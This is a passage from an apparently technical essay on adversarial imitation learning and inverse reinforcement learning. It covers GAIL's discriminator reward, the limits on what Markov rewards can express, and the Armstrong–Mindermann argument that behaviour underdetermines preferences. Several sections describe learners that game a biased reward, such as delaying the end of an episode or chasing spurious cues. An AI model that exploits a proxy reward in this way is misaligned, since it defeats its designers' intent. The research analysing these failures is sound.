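If we treat each attempt in Christiano's blocks example as a single choice, a robot that always stacks slowly has the maximum divergence from the person, 1.39, while a robot that always fails has a divergence of 1.19. No mixture of slow stacking and failing has a lower divergence than failing every time, so a robot trained to minimise it would learn to knock the blocks over.

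### The training loop and the first results

GAIL never solves the classification problem completely before moving on. It alternates small steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that its output rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the learner's.
3. Score the learner's pairs with −log(1 − D), and change the policy slightly so that it earns a higher return.
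4. Go back to the beginning with the new policy.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using policies trained on the true reward as experts. With four short demonstrations of HalfCheetah, a running robot, GAIL scored 4,516 and the expert 4,463. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, scored −494. On the humanoid task, with 80 demonstrations, GAIL scored 10,201, the expert 9,575 and cloning 1,397.

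Cloning does badly with little data because a small error takes the learner to a state the expert never visited, where its next error is likely to be larger. GAIL's learner practises in the environment and receives a low reward when it drifts away from the expert's behaviour. However, cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

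These scores support imitation by its own standard, since the copied policies earned the expert's return in the expert's environment. But the experts were all trained policies, not people. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents and found that performance depends heavily on whether the demonstrations come from a human or an algorithm.

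### What the discriminator measures

GAIL does produce something that looks like a reward function, so it is natural to ask whether it contains any information about the task. For a given state-action pair, the best value of D solves d_E / D = d_π / (1 − D), which gives

D = d_E / (d_E + d_π)

The reward is then −log(1 − D) = log(1 + d_E / d_π). It depends on how often the expert does something relative to how often the learner currently does it.

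In the kitchen example, the designer accepts routes A, B and C, but not D, in which the robot breaks the vase. The table shows the ideal discriminator's reward for each route against three learners.

| Route | Expert's share | Learner takes each route equally often | Learner takes A 90% and B 10% of the time | Learner matches the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 1.386 | 0.606 | 0.693 |
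| B | 0.25 | 0.693 | 1.253 | 0.693 |
| C | 0 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |
| D | 0 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

A's reward is twice B's when the learner chooses uniformly, but half of B's when the learner overuses A, even though the task and the expert are the same. The reward measures which behaviour the learner needs more of to resemble the expert, so it depends on what the learner is doing now.

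Route C gets the same score as route D, which breaks the vase, as long as the learner still tries both. Once the learner stops taking them, there is no data on either route, so the best discriminator is undefined for both. A real neural network will still score them, but only by extrapolating from other data.

When the learner matches the expert, every state-action pair it visits gets a reward of log 2 ≈ 0.693. GAIL aims for this result, in which the reward is the same for A and B.

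The same thing happens within a single round of training. In Santana's example, a discriminator scores the expert's behaviour 0.9 and the learner's 0.3. The learner improves until it scores 0.7, and the next discriminator update lowers the score for the same behaviour to 0.5.

The discriminator can also learn differences that have little to do with the task. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the machine can't learn to. The classifier may learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. A learner trained on this rule chases stars and may score few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. Christiano prefers to call the learned function a "classifier" because the word is less loaded than "reward".

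### When training has finished

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, tested how a discriminator's scores change over training. They ran GAIL on HalfCheetah and saved the discriminator every five rounds. Separately, they trained a policy on the true reward and kept the data it produced at every stage, from clumsy early attempts to skilled running. Then they scored all of it with each saved discriminator.

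The early discriminators were good at telling low-return behaviour from the expert's. The converged discriminator had lost this ability and gave higher rewards to low-return data than to high-return data. Luo, Cao and Yu attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones. By the end of training, the discriminator has long been trained only on near-expert behaviour. A new policy trained from scratch on its reward therefore starts with the kind of behaviour that the discriminator scores least accurately.

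Luo, Cao and Yu also measured how often a learned reward matches the true one on whether a policy has just improved. They changed the strength of gravity and trained new policies on the learned rewards. GAIL's reward matched the true reward on 70% of updates for Hopper, the one-legged robot, and 63% for HalfCheetah, but only 26% for the four-legged Ant, which is worse than chance. Training the discriminator on all the learner's past behaviour helped on three of the four robots. Luo, Cao and Yu's own method, which averages the discriminators saved during training and hides information about the next state from them, matched on more than 90% of updates for all four. The changed gravity makes it hard to tell how much of GAIL's failure came from its dependence on the policy and how much from the new dynamics. The separate HalfCheetah experiment gives clearer evidence on this point because its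 environment stayed the same.

GAIL's training may not settle at the point where learner and expert match. In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) modelled this training with differential equations and examined the case where the learner already matches the expert and the discriminator D is ½ everywhere. The discriminator stays constant, but the policy moves away because the reward is the same whatever the learner does. Only the entropy bonus still influences the policy, and it favours more random behaviour than the expert's. Setting the bonus's weight to zero makes the matching point an equilibrium again.

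Ho and Ermon set the weight to zero on every task except Reacher, so the theorem doesn't apply to most of their experiments. Even when an equilibrium exists, training may not reach it, and GAIL's performance often oscillates. Luo, Pearce and colleagues reduced the oscillation by adding a term to the training objective that pulls D towards ½, although their proof that this kind of correction works covers only a simplified one-step problem. The correction flattens the reward, which helps the learner imitate but removes some of the information that a new learner could have used.

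### Rewards for staying in the game

The derivation of GAIL assumes that a task goes on forever. Many real tasks end, and most implementations give zero reward after that. Since the reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, the learner can then get more total reward by not finishing the task.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, give a small example. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps in both cases, so the ideal D for it is ½ and the reward is 0.693. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the learner's, so D is ⅔ and the reward is 1.099. The step backwards earns nothing because the expert never takes it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are

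expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 ≈ 1.78

learner: 0.693 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.693 + 0.97 × 1.099 ≈ 2.44

The detour still earns the learner more reward, even though the discriminator has correctly identified the backward step as the learner's. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) work out a more general case in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. Even if the discriminator gives a fixed reward for every expert action and nothing for any other, a learner that circles just before the goal earns more discounted reward than the expert whenever the discount factor is above about 0.62, and typical values are close to 1.

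Using log D as the reward reverses the problem. This reward is always negative, so the learner loses less by ending the episode as soon as possible. That helps if reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. In the simpler of their test environments, Jena and colleagues fixed D at ½, so that the demonstrations had no influence, and the agent still learned to complete the task. If there is also a quick way to fail, such as stepping into lava, the same reward can push the learner towards failure.

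This makes the early successes of adversarial imitation harder to interpret. Orsini and colleagues found that the always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives on five tasks, including Hopper, Ant and the humanoid, where episodes vary in length and longer ones tend to mean better behaviour. They suggest that much of the learning came from the reward's bias towards longer episodes and not from imitation. But GAIL matched the expert with four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, which isn't one of these tasks, so the bias can't explain all of the early successes.

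Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by treating the end of an episode as a separate state, which the agent enters and never leaves, and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it. A learner that delays the ending reaches this state later than the expert, so the state becomes attractive. In Orsini and colleagues' tests, the advantage of the positive reward disappeared once they added this state. This suggests that the bias comes from how implementations handle endings, not from occupancy matching itself.

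The solution also has a weakness, because every episode ends in the same state, however it went. Jena and colleagues mention a robot that breaks a glass it is supposed to pick up. Breaking the glass and picking it up both lead to the final state, and if much of the return comes from being there, they can look almost equally good. When Jena and colleagues tested Kostrikov and colleagues' method in grid worlds with several ways to finish, it converged to poor policies.

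### Can a better formula help?

Perhaps the problem is only the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) separate two steps that GAIL combines. First, the discriminator estimates the density ratio, u = d_E / d_π, for each state-action pair. The second step, which they call reward assignment, turns this ratio into a number for the learner to maximise. Researchers have worked much more on improving the estimate than the assignment.

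Chirra and colleagues searched for a better assignment automatically. They had a language model write and recombine candidate formulas as computer code. For each of 200 candidates, they trained a policy on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders and measured how closely it behaved like the expert. The winner, which they call DAIL, is

r = ½ · sigmoid(log u) · (tanh(log u) + 1)

which simplifies to u³ / ((1 + u)(1 + u²)). It reduced the distance to the expert's behaviour by 20% compared with GAIL, and it also did better than the older formulas on most measures in games and robot tasks that played no part in the search. The advantage isn't universal. Across five ways of regularising the discriminator, DAIL beat GAIL in three. Chirra and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula doesn't correspond to any valid divergence of the kind behind the older methods, so it comes without their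 theoretical guarantees.

They attribute the improvement to how the formula treats poor behaviour. During training, near-random actions tend to have a log-ratio of around −2. GAIL's formula gives these actions a reward of 0.127, about 18% of its reward for a perfect match, while DAIL's gives them 0.002, less than 1% of its own reward for a perfect match. GAIL therefore consistently rewards the learner for behaviour that looks nothing like the expert's.

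The next table applies several formulas to the kitchen, for a learner that takes each route equally often. FAIRL is an earlier variant that penalises the learner heavily wherever the expert's share is much larger than its own. It did badly in tests by Chirra and colleagues and in tests by Orsini and colleagues.

| Formula | Route A (u = 3) | Route B (u = 1) | Routes C and D (u = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
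| GAIL: log(1 + u) | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Always negative: log D | −0.288 | −0.693 | Minus infinity |
| AIRL: log u | 1.099 | 0 | Minus infinity |
| FAIRL: −u log u | −3.296 | 0 | 0 |
| DAIL | 0.675 | 0.25 | 0 |

C and D are equal under every formula because each formula's only input is the ratio, which is zero for both routes. The formulas differ on almost everything else. A better formula can make training more stable, but it can't distinguish a harmless route from a harmful one when the expert took neither.

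### Copying only part of the expert

In practice GAIL can also miss some of what the expert did show. In *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017) trained 60 policies to move a simulated two-legged walker forwards and backwards at different speeds and in several odd styles. They trained GAIL on 1,200 demonstrations from all 60. The resulting policy mixed different behaviours together instead of reproducing any coherently, and it showed much less variety than the demonstrations.

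Wang and colleagues relate GAIL's loss of variety to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which tends to favour covering a few common behaviours well. The divergence is still lowest at an exact match, so the narrowing must come from policies that can't represent the whole mixture or from training that stops too early. The penalty for leaving out a behaviour can be small. A kitchen robot that always takes route A is at a distance of 0.19 from the expert, on a scale that goes up to 1.39. Wang and colleagues restored much of the variety by giving both the policy and the discriminator a summary of each demonstration to imitate. Their evidence that GAIL lost variety comes from videos rather than a measurement.

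The robot can drop route B without harm, because the designer is happy with A. Meshing the routes is riskier, because half of one acceptable route joined to half of another may be unacceptable, as with the doctor's two drugs.

### The reply that nobody promised a reward

Defenders of GAIL can say that most of these criticisms are irrelevant, because it was never meant to produce a reusable reward. Ho and Ermon described the discriminator as a "local cost function" that provides a learning signal to the policy. In a footnote, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify GAIL as an IRL method, because it doesn't recover the reward function. Ten years after GAIL appeared, *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still presents it as a form of occupancy matching. On this account, the discriminator is only a means of training the policy, and a constant reward at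 the end of training is a sign that training has succeeded.

The reply is right about what Ho and Ermon set out to do. It also means that GAIL's good scores are no evidence that its discriminator has learned the task. Researchers who reuse a trained discriminator as a reward, or modify it to yield a transferable one, as AIRL does, need separate evidence that the resulting reward works.

The survival bias and the lost variety are different because they affect the policy itself. For example, a learner that circles in front of the goal has failed to imitate the expert.

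Even a perfect imitator earns only the expert's return on the designer's reward, which may be low if the expert is careless or wants something else. It also needs the environment to stay the same. For example, GAIL's policy did badly on Fu and colleagues' disabled ant.

If someone blocks routes A and B in the kitchen, the copied policy has no demonstration to follow. The designer would like the robot to take route C, but neither the policy nor the discriminator contains information that favours C over D.

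## The view that a task is a set of acceptable behaviours

The kitchen's designer would accept any route except D, where the vase breaks. The expert used a mix of routes A and B, but the designer never asked for that mix, and a robot that always takes route C would do just as well. Some researchers conclude that a learner should aim for the whole set of acceptable behaviours. On this view, a learner whose reward singles out what the expert happened to do has learned the wrong thing.

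### Task-aligned rewards

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a task as a partial order on policies together with a non-empty set of acceptable policies, Π_acc. The partial order ranks policies but can leave some pairs unranked. Every acceptable policy must rank at least as high as every unacceptable one.

Let U_r(π) be the expected return of policy π under reward r. The reward is task-aligned if every unacceptable policy π satisfies

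U_r(π) < min over π′ in Π_acc of U_r(π′)

In other words, even the lowest-scoring acceptable policy scores higher than every unacceptable one. The table applies this test to the kitchen, for robots that always take the same route.

| Reward | A | B | C | D | Task-aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Unequal scores | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| GAIL's ideal discriminator, learner takes each route equally often | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | No |
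| An expert who only wants a short trip | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | No |

The second row passes, so a reward may rank A above B even though the designer doesn't. The discriminator fails only because C does not rank above D.

The last row shows a problem with trying to recover the expert's own reward. This expert cares about distance but not about vases, and D is shorter than C. The expert's best route is A, which is acceptable, so the demonstrations look fine. But if A and B are blocked, a robot with exactly the expert's reward takes D. Zhou and Li point out that an expert's reward can fail to be task-aligned even when the expert's best policy is acceptable.

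A robot can also vary its route, which makes the test harder. Under the unequal scores, a robot that splits its trips between A and D earns 1.5 on average, more than one that always takes C. Under "vase intact", the return is the share of trips on which the vase survives. That reward stays task-aligned whether the designer forbids all breakages or tolerates one in a hundred. An earlier paper, *PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023), describes tasks this way, as pass-or-fail tests such as reaching a target with a probability above 90%.

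### A task that no reward can express

Reinforcement learning researchers often assume that any goal can be expressed as maximising a reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this assumption for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. All the step-by-step rewards discussed so far are Markov rewards.

Abel and colleagues imagined a designer, Alice, who must use a reward to convey a task to a learner, Bob. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial order on policies, or a partial order on trajectories of a fixed length. An example of the last is "safely reach the goal in under thirty steps, or at least reach the subgoal in under twenty". For each type, they proved that there are some tasks in some environments that no Markov reward can convey.

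A small example is enough to prove this for acceptable sets. Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with two corridors. Each trip takes it down one of them at random, with equal probability, whatever it does. In each corridor it can keep left or keep right. The staff can get used to either side, but they collide with a robot that keeps left in one corridor and right in the other.

Let a and b be the total expected reward for keeping left and right in corridor 1, and let c and d be the same for corridor 2.

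| Corridor 1 | Corridor 2 | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | a + c |
| Right | Right | Yes | b + d |
| Left | Right | No | a + d |
| Right | Left | No | b + c |

The two acceptable returns add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy beat each unacceptable policy, the first total would have to be larger. So no Markov reward is task-aligned here. (The proof by Abel and colleagues uses the mirror image, in which the agent must choose different actions in the two states.)

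A reward can still pick out one of the two conventions. With a = c = 1 and b = d = 0, keeping left everywhere earns 2, the two inconsistent policies earn 1, and keeping right everywhere earns 0. A learner that finds the best policy will therefore keep left everywhere, which is acceptable. But if a row of cabinets later blocks the left side of corridor 1, the best policy under the same reward is to keep right in corridor 1 and left in corridor 2, which is unacceptable.

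### Which sets are expressible

The corridor task fails because the right choice in one place depends on the choice in another. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can make exactly the policies in a set optimal if and only if the set consists of all policies that take only permitted actions, with those actions listed separately for each state. One such reward is 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other.

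Many safety rules, such as "never push the vase", have this form, but a rule like "always move in the same direction" does not. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, then so is any policy that goes north in some places and east in others, even though it breaks the rule.

Task alignment is a looser standard, because the acceptable policies don't need to have equal returns. Suppose the staff object only to a robot that keeps right in both corridors. No reward can give the other three policies equal returns and this one a lower return. But a reward of 1 for keeping left and 0 for keeping right gives the three acceptable policies returns of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one a return of 0.

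Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward if there is one, for tasks where policies don't randomise. It needs a full description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. It works as follows:

1. Find the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Calculate the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
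3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. A policy's return is its occupancy measure times the rewards, so "this policy beats that one by at least ε" is a linear inequality.
4. Use linear programming to find the rewards with the largest ε. If ε can't be above zero, no suitable reward exists.

Checking the fringe is enough because any policy can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, without its return ever falling. If every acceptable policy beats every fringe policy, the optimal policy must be acceptable, so the path to it from an unacceptable policy must include a fringe policy. The unacceptable policy therefore scores no higher than that fringe policy, which scores below all the acceptable ones.

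In the corridors, the fringe consists of the two inconsistent policies. The algorithm requires a + c ≥ a + d + ε and b + d ≥ b + c + ε. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so the algorithm correctly reports that there is no solution.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the input, but the input can be huge. With three actions, an environment has 81 deterministic policies if it has four states and about 3.5 billion if it has twenty. More importantly for IRL, someone has to supply the set of acceptable policies, and a list of demonstrations is not that set.

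### How often a reward exists

Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on small random environments, most with four states and three actions. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually with two policies per set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward was higher when acceptable policies could have different returns, and it fell as the policies in a set differed more from one another.

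These results show that inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived examples like the corridors. We can't infer from them how common such tasks are in practice, because nobody chooses acceptable behaviours at random. Real acceptable policies often share a simple property, such as leaving the vase alone, while two random policies usually have nothing in common. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on the environments they used.

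A second experiment used two very cautious policies as the acceptable set for a small grid containing a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. The paper's algorithm found a reward for this set, and a standard learning method trained on that reward quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the method learned slightly different behaviour. So a reward can convey an acceptable set well when the designer already knows the set.

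A reward that captures a task in one environment may not capture it in another. Abel and colleagues describe two worlds with the same two states and the same actions. The action that keeps the agent in place in the first world moves it to the other state in the second. The same policies are acceptable in both worlds. Each world has a suitable reward on states, but no single reward on states works for both. A reward on actions would work in both worlds, so a method that allows only state rewards, such as AIRL, would rule out that solution.

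### Several requirements, and risk

Designers often have more than one objective. They may want a robot to be safe first and fast second, or to do reasonably well on its worst measure. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same way as a rule for combining objectives only if the rule amounts to a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards. "Safety first, speed as a tie-break" is not a weighted sum, because no amount of speed makes up for any loss of safety. Apart from degenerate cases, "maximise the worse of the two" and "be as fast as possible once safety reaches a threshold" are not weighted sums either.

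This theorem sets a stricter standard than task alignment, since the reward has to rank every pair of policies correctly. Skalse and Abate defend this standard by arguing that learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so a reward has to rank imperfect ones correctly too. If only the single best policy matters, the problem disappears, because every policy that doesn't randomise and depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward.

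Whether a single reward function can capture a set of acceptable policies can depend on how many requirements define the set. If the only requirement is that the vase stays intact on at least 99% of trips, a reward for intact vases is task-aligned, because the acceptable policies are exactly those with a high enough return. If there are two such thresholds, it can be impossible to combine them into one task-aligned reward.

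Zhou and Li give an example in which a policy must reach each of two places with a probability of at least 0.5 within five steps. Only one choice affects the outcome, and a successful policy must take one particular action there with a probability between 0.5 and 125/178 (about 0.70). Maximum-entropy IRL put all the reward on one of the two places. The best policy for that reward always takes the action, and it reaches the other place less than a quarter of the time. Different weights would not solve this, because a Markov reward always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, and every such policy fails this task.

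Attitudes to risk cause a related problem. A designer might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the second averages 5.5. Economists represent this preference with a utility that grows more slowly than the payoff, such as its square root. The sure 5 then has a utility of 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

But the square root of a total is not a sum of separate scores for each step, because the value of one more unit depends on how much the agent already has. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns can differ only by a scale factor and a constant. So no Markov reward can, in general, turn a return into its square root. Some can in particular environments, such as those where the final state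 reveals the whole history, but such a reward would not give the same behaviour elsewhere.

Some tasks depend on what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and reward the agent for staying in those states. The list changes with the environment, so no single reward function expresses the instruction in every environment.

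### Richer ways to state a task

Most of these impossibility results concern Markov rewards, so one reply is to let the reward depend on what has already happened. A reward machine does this with a small set of internal states. Events in the environment move the machine between these states, and each move has a reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the example of fetching coffee and then going to the office. The robot's position alone can't determine the reward, because arriving at the office counts only if the robot has already been to the coffee machine. As *RM-VLM* (2026) explains, the reward becomes Markov again once the agent's state includes the machine's internal state.

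For the corridors, the reward machine only has to store which side the robot used last. A reward of 1 for using the same side again gives both acceptable policies the highest possible return, while the inconsistent ones miss that reward about half the time. Standard algorithms can then train the robot, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) notes of reward machines in general. The difficulty is deciding what the machine should store. Abel and colleagues left out rewards that depend on the full history partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length.

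A task can also be specified by constraints, which require the agent to keep several returns above set limits instead of maximising one return. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a reward with several components can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. For example, two constraints can require the robot to keep left equally often in both corridors. Of the four policies in the table, only the acceptable ones do so.

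However, a robot that tosses a coin on every trip also keeps left equally often in both corridors, and the staff would keep colliding with it. Constraints on occupancy measures can't exclude this robot without also excluding one that tosses a coin once and then always keeps to the side it chose. The same weakness let an imitator switch the doctor's patients between drugs.

A designer can also score whole trajectories, for example 1 if the robot used the same side throughout and 0 otherwise. So the corridor result doesn't contradict the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that anyone with suitably consistent preferences acts as if maximising an expected utility. That utility applies to complete outcomes and may not split into a score for each step. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* warns against reading the theorem as proof that Markov rewards can express every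 reasonable preference. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a later result showing that a Markov reward does exist when preferences satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, as well as the original four.

Whole-trajectory scores have limits too. In a single round of rock, paper, scissors, no way of scoring the outcome makes "play each with equal probability" the only best policy, because a random mix of moves never has a higher average score than the best single move in it.

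*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including reward machines, logical formulas about sequences of events, and several kinds of multi-objective reward. It found none that was both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods. For example, reward machines and logical formulas can each express tasks that the other cannot. Markov rewards remain popular largely because efficient planning and learning algorithms exist for them. Specialised algorithms can handle some of the other forms, but Subramani and colleagues note that many reward-learning methods still assume a Markov reward.

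### When a suitable reward exists but the demonstrations don't reveal it

In the kitchen, unlike the corridors, a simple task-aligned reward exists: 1, 1, 1, 0. But the expert took neither C nor D, so the trips fit 1, 1, 0, 1 equally well. A reward machine wouldn't help, because it tracks the robot's past and the missing information is about the vase.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that several rewards usually fit the same policy. Zhou and Li therefore treat demonstrations as weak evidence that narrows down a set of candidate rewards. Their algorithm, PAGAR, trains a policy to do well across the whole set.

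Richer rewards can solve the corridor problem but make this one worse, because more rewards then fit the same data. Suppose the delivery robot learns from a porter who always keeps left. A reward machine can express "either side, as long as it's the same one", but it can also express "always left" or "left for the first thousand trips, then right". If the porter's record covers fewer than a thousand trips, it fits all three equally well. It contains no trips on the right, so it doesn't show whether the staff would have minded one.

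## The view that behaviour is poor evidence of what people want

A longer record of the porter wouldn't show why he keeps left. He may like the left side, he may do it out of habit, or he may wrongly believe that the right side is closed. Sceptics about IRL argue that no amount of watching can settle such questions. Behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how they choose, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

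Suppose Bob has smoked for thirty years and would keep smoking even if his doctor offered him a cure that always worked. He may enjoy smoking more than he minds the risks, or he may wish he were a non-smoker but be addicted and expect to relapse whatever he tries. Either way, he will buy cigarettes and turn down the cure. The difference matters to an assistant trying to help him, which might offer him a cigarette if it believes he values smoking.

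The record of Bob's smoking doesn't show whether he prefers smoking and is wrong about himself when he says otherwise, or is right about himself and smokes anyway. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption about which of his acts reveal what he wants.

### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem mathematically. A "planner" is whatever turns a person's wants into behaviour, including skills, biases and false beliefs. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so p(R) = π. The observer knows what the person would do in every state, which is all of π, and has to work out p and R.

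Any reward function R can fit a policy π, because there is a planner that ignores R and returns π. Some of the planner-reward pairs that fit are very simple, including three for Bob in which the planner considers only the immediate reward.

| Planner | Reward | What Bob is like |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for smoking, 0 for not smoking | He wants to smoke, and does |
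| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for smoking, 0 for not smoking | He hates smoking, and always does what he hates most |
| Smokes whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | He has habits but no wants |

The same reversal works for realistic explanations. Suppose p is a detailed model of a person with ordinary human weaknesses and R is a plausible reward. Let −p be the planner that responds to each reward as p would respond to its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so someone who pursues R with a few weaknesses behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and consistently fails to achieve it.

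Not knowing the planner is a separate problem from the ambiguity that remains when the observer knows the planner exactly. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can remove much of that ambiguity, but it need not help if the planner is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how large a robot's regret could then be, where regret is the difference between the best possible return and the return the robot actually gets. Whatever the robot does, there is some reward that observation cannot rule out under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

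### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right one

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. It would be natural to expect this to eliminate the Bob who always does what he hates most. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. Their argument has three steps:

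1. Given any pair that fits, a program can produce π by applying the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than π itself.
2. Given π, a few more lines of code produce any of the three pairs in the table. Those pairs are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes two minus signs, so a realistic reward and its opposite are about equally simple.

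They also argue that the realistic pair is far more complex than the three in the table. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the first three steps are enough to show that simplicity gives no basis for choosing between R and −R.

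The argument depends a little on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the realistic pair has the one-character program "0". But it only requires a language in which operations such as negation and finding a maximum are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

A more important limit is that the result concerns only simplicity. People guess each other's wants every day, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions and think a machine will need some too, because it can't get them from observation. Even a weak assumption, that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want, lets us rule out the possibility that Bob always does what he hates most. We still can't tell whether he values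 smoking or is addicted.

### Which mistakes about the expert are harmless

IRL methods avoid the impossibility result by assuming a particular planner. The three usual assumptions are that the expert is always optimal, that the expert maximises causal entropy, and that the expert is Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the best return available after that action and β measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. None of these assumptions describes people accurately, so it matters how much the error affects the learned reward.

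Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless if the data are unlimited. They counted an error as harmless if the learned reward had the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranked all policies in the same order.

| Assumed expert | Real experts for whom the best policies still come out right | Real experts for whom the whole ranking still comes out right |
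|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Only optimal ones | None, not even optimal ones |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any who sometimes take every action but take the best ones most often | Boltzmann-rational ones with any β |
| Maximises causal entropy | Some others, with no simple description | Entropy maximisers with any weight on entropy |

The Boltzmann assumption therefore works for a person who makes many mistakes, as long as the best action is still the most common one in every state. It fails when a person's usual choice is a mistake, as Bob's is if he would be better off not smoking.

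None of the three assumptions is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate found this surprising for the discount factor, since researchers often choose it arbitrarily. They supposed at the time that a small error would still give roughly the right reward. Two years later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that it may not. They used a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank policies identically and 1 when they rank them in reverse. For any decision rule that potential shaping leaves unchanged, any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. They proved a similar result for small errors in the transition probabilities.

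This can happen at the junction from earlier, where the expert earns 1 for going right and nothing for anything else. Suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.9 but the IRL method assumes 0.89. The method might learn a reward of 1 for going right, −890 for going left and +1000 for the next step after going left. With a discount factor of 0.89, going left is worth −890 + 0.89 × 1000 = 0, so this reward fits the expert's behaviour perfectly. With the correct factor of 0.9, going left is worth −890 + 900 = 10, so a robot that plans with that factor goes left. A smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect if the rewards were larger.

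Results may be better in practice, because these rewards are strangely large and a method that penalises large rewards would not choose them. Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as a worst case, and agree that limiting the possible rewards could avoid some of these failures. But whoever sets the limits has to be sure they don't exclude the true reward.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as serious. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 gets 0.001 more reward from tea than from coffee. They choose tea 50.025% of the time. If the data put the share at 49.975%, the learned reward reverses their preference and ranks coffee first. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous decision rule has this weakness. The reversal is harmless if the person hardly cares about the drinks. But a nearly even split could also come from someone who cares a great deal and chooses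 very unreliably, and the two cases can't be told apart from the choices alone.

### The case for better models of people

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They asked whether the inferred reward becomes more accurate as the human model does. If so, research on human biases is worthwhile even though no model will ever be perfect. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real choice probabilities, which is zero for a perfect model, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

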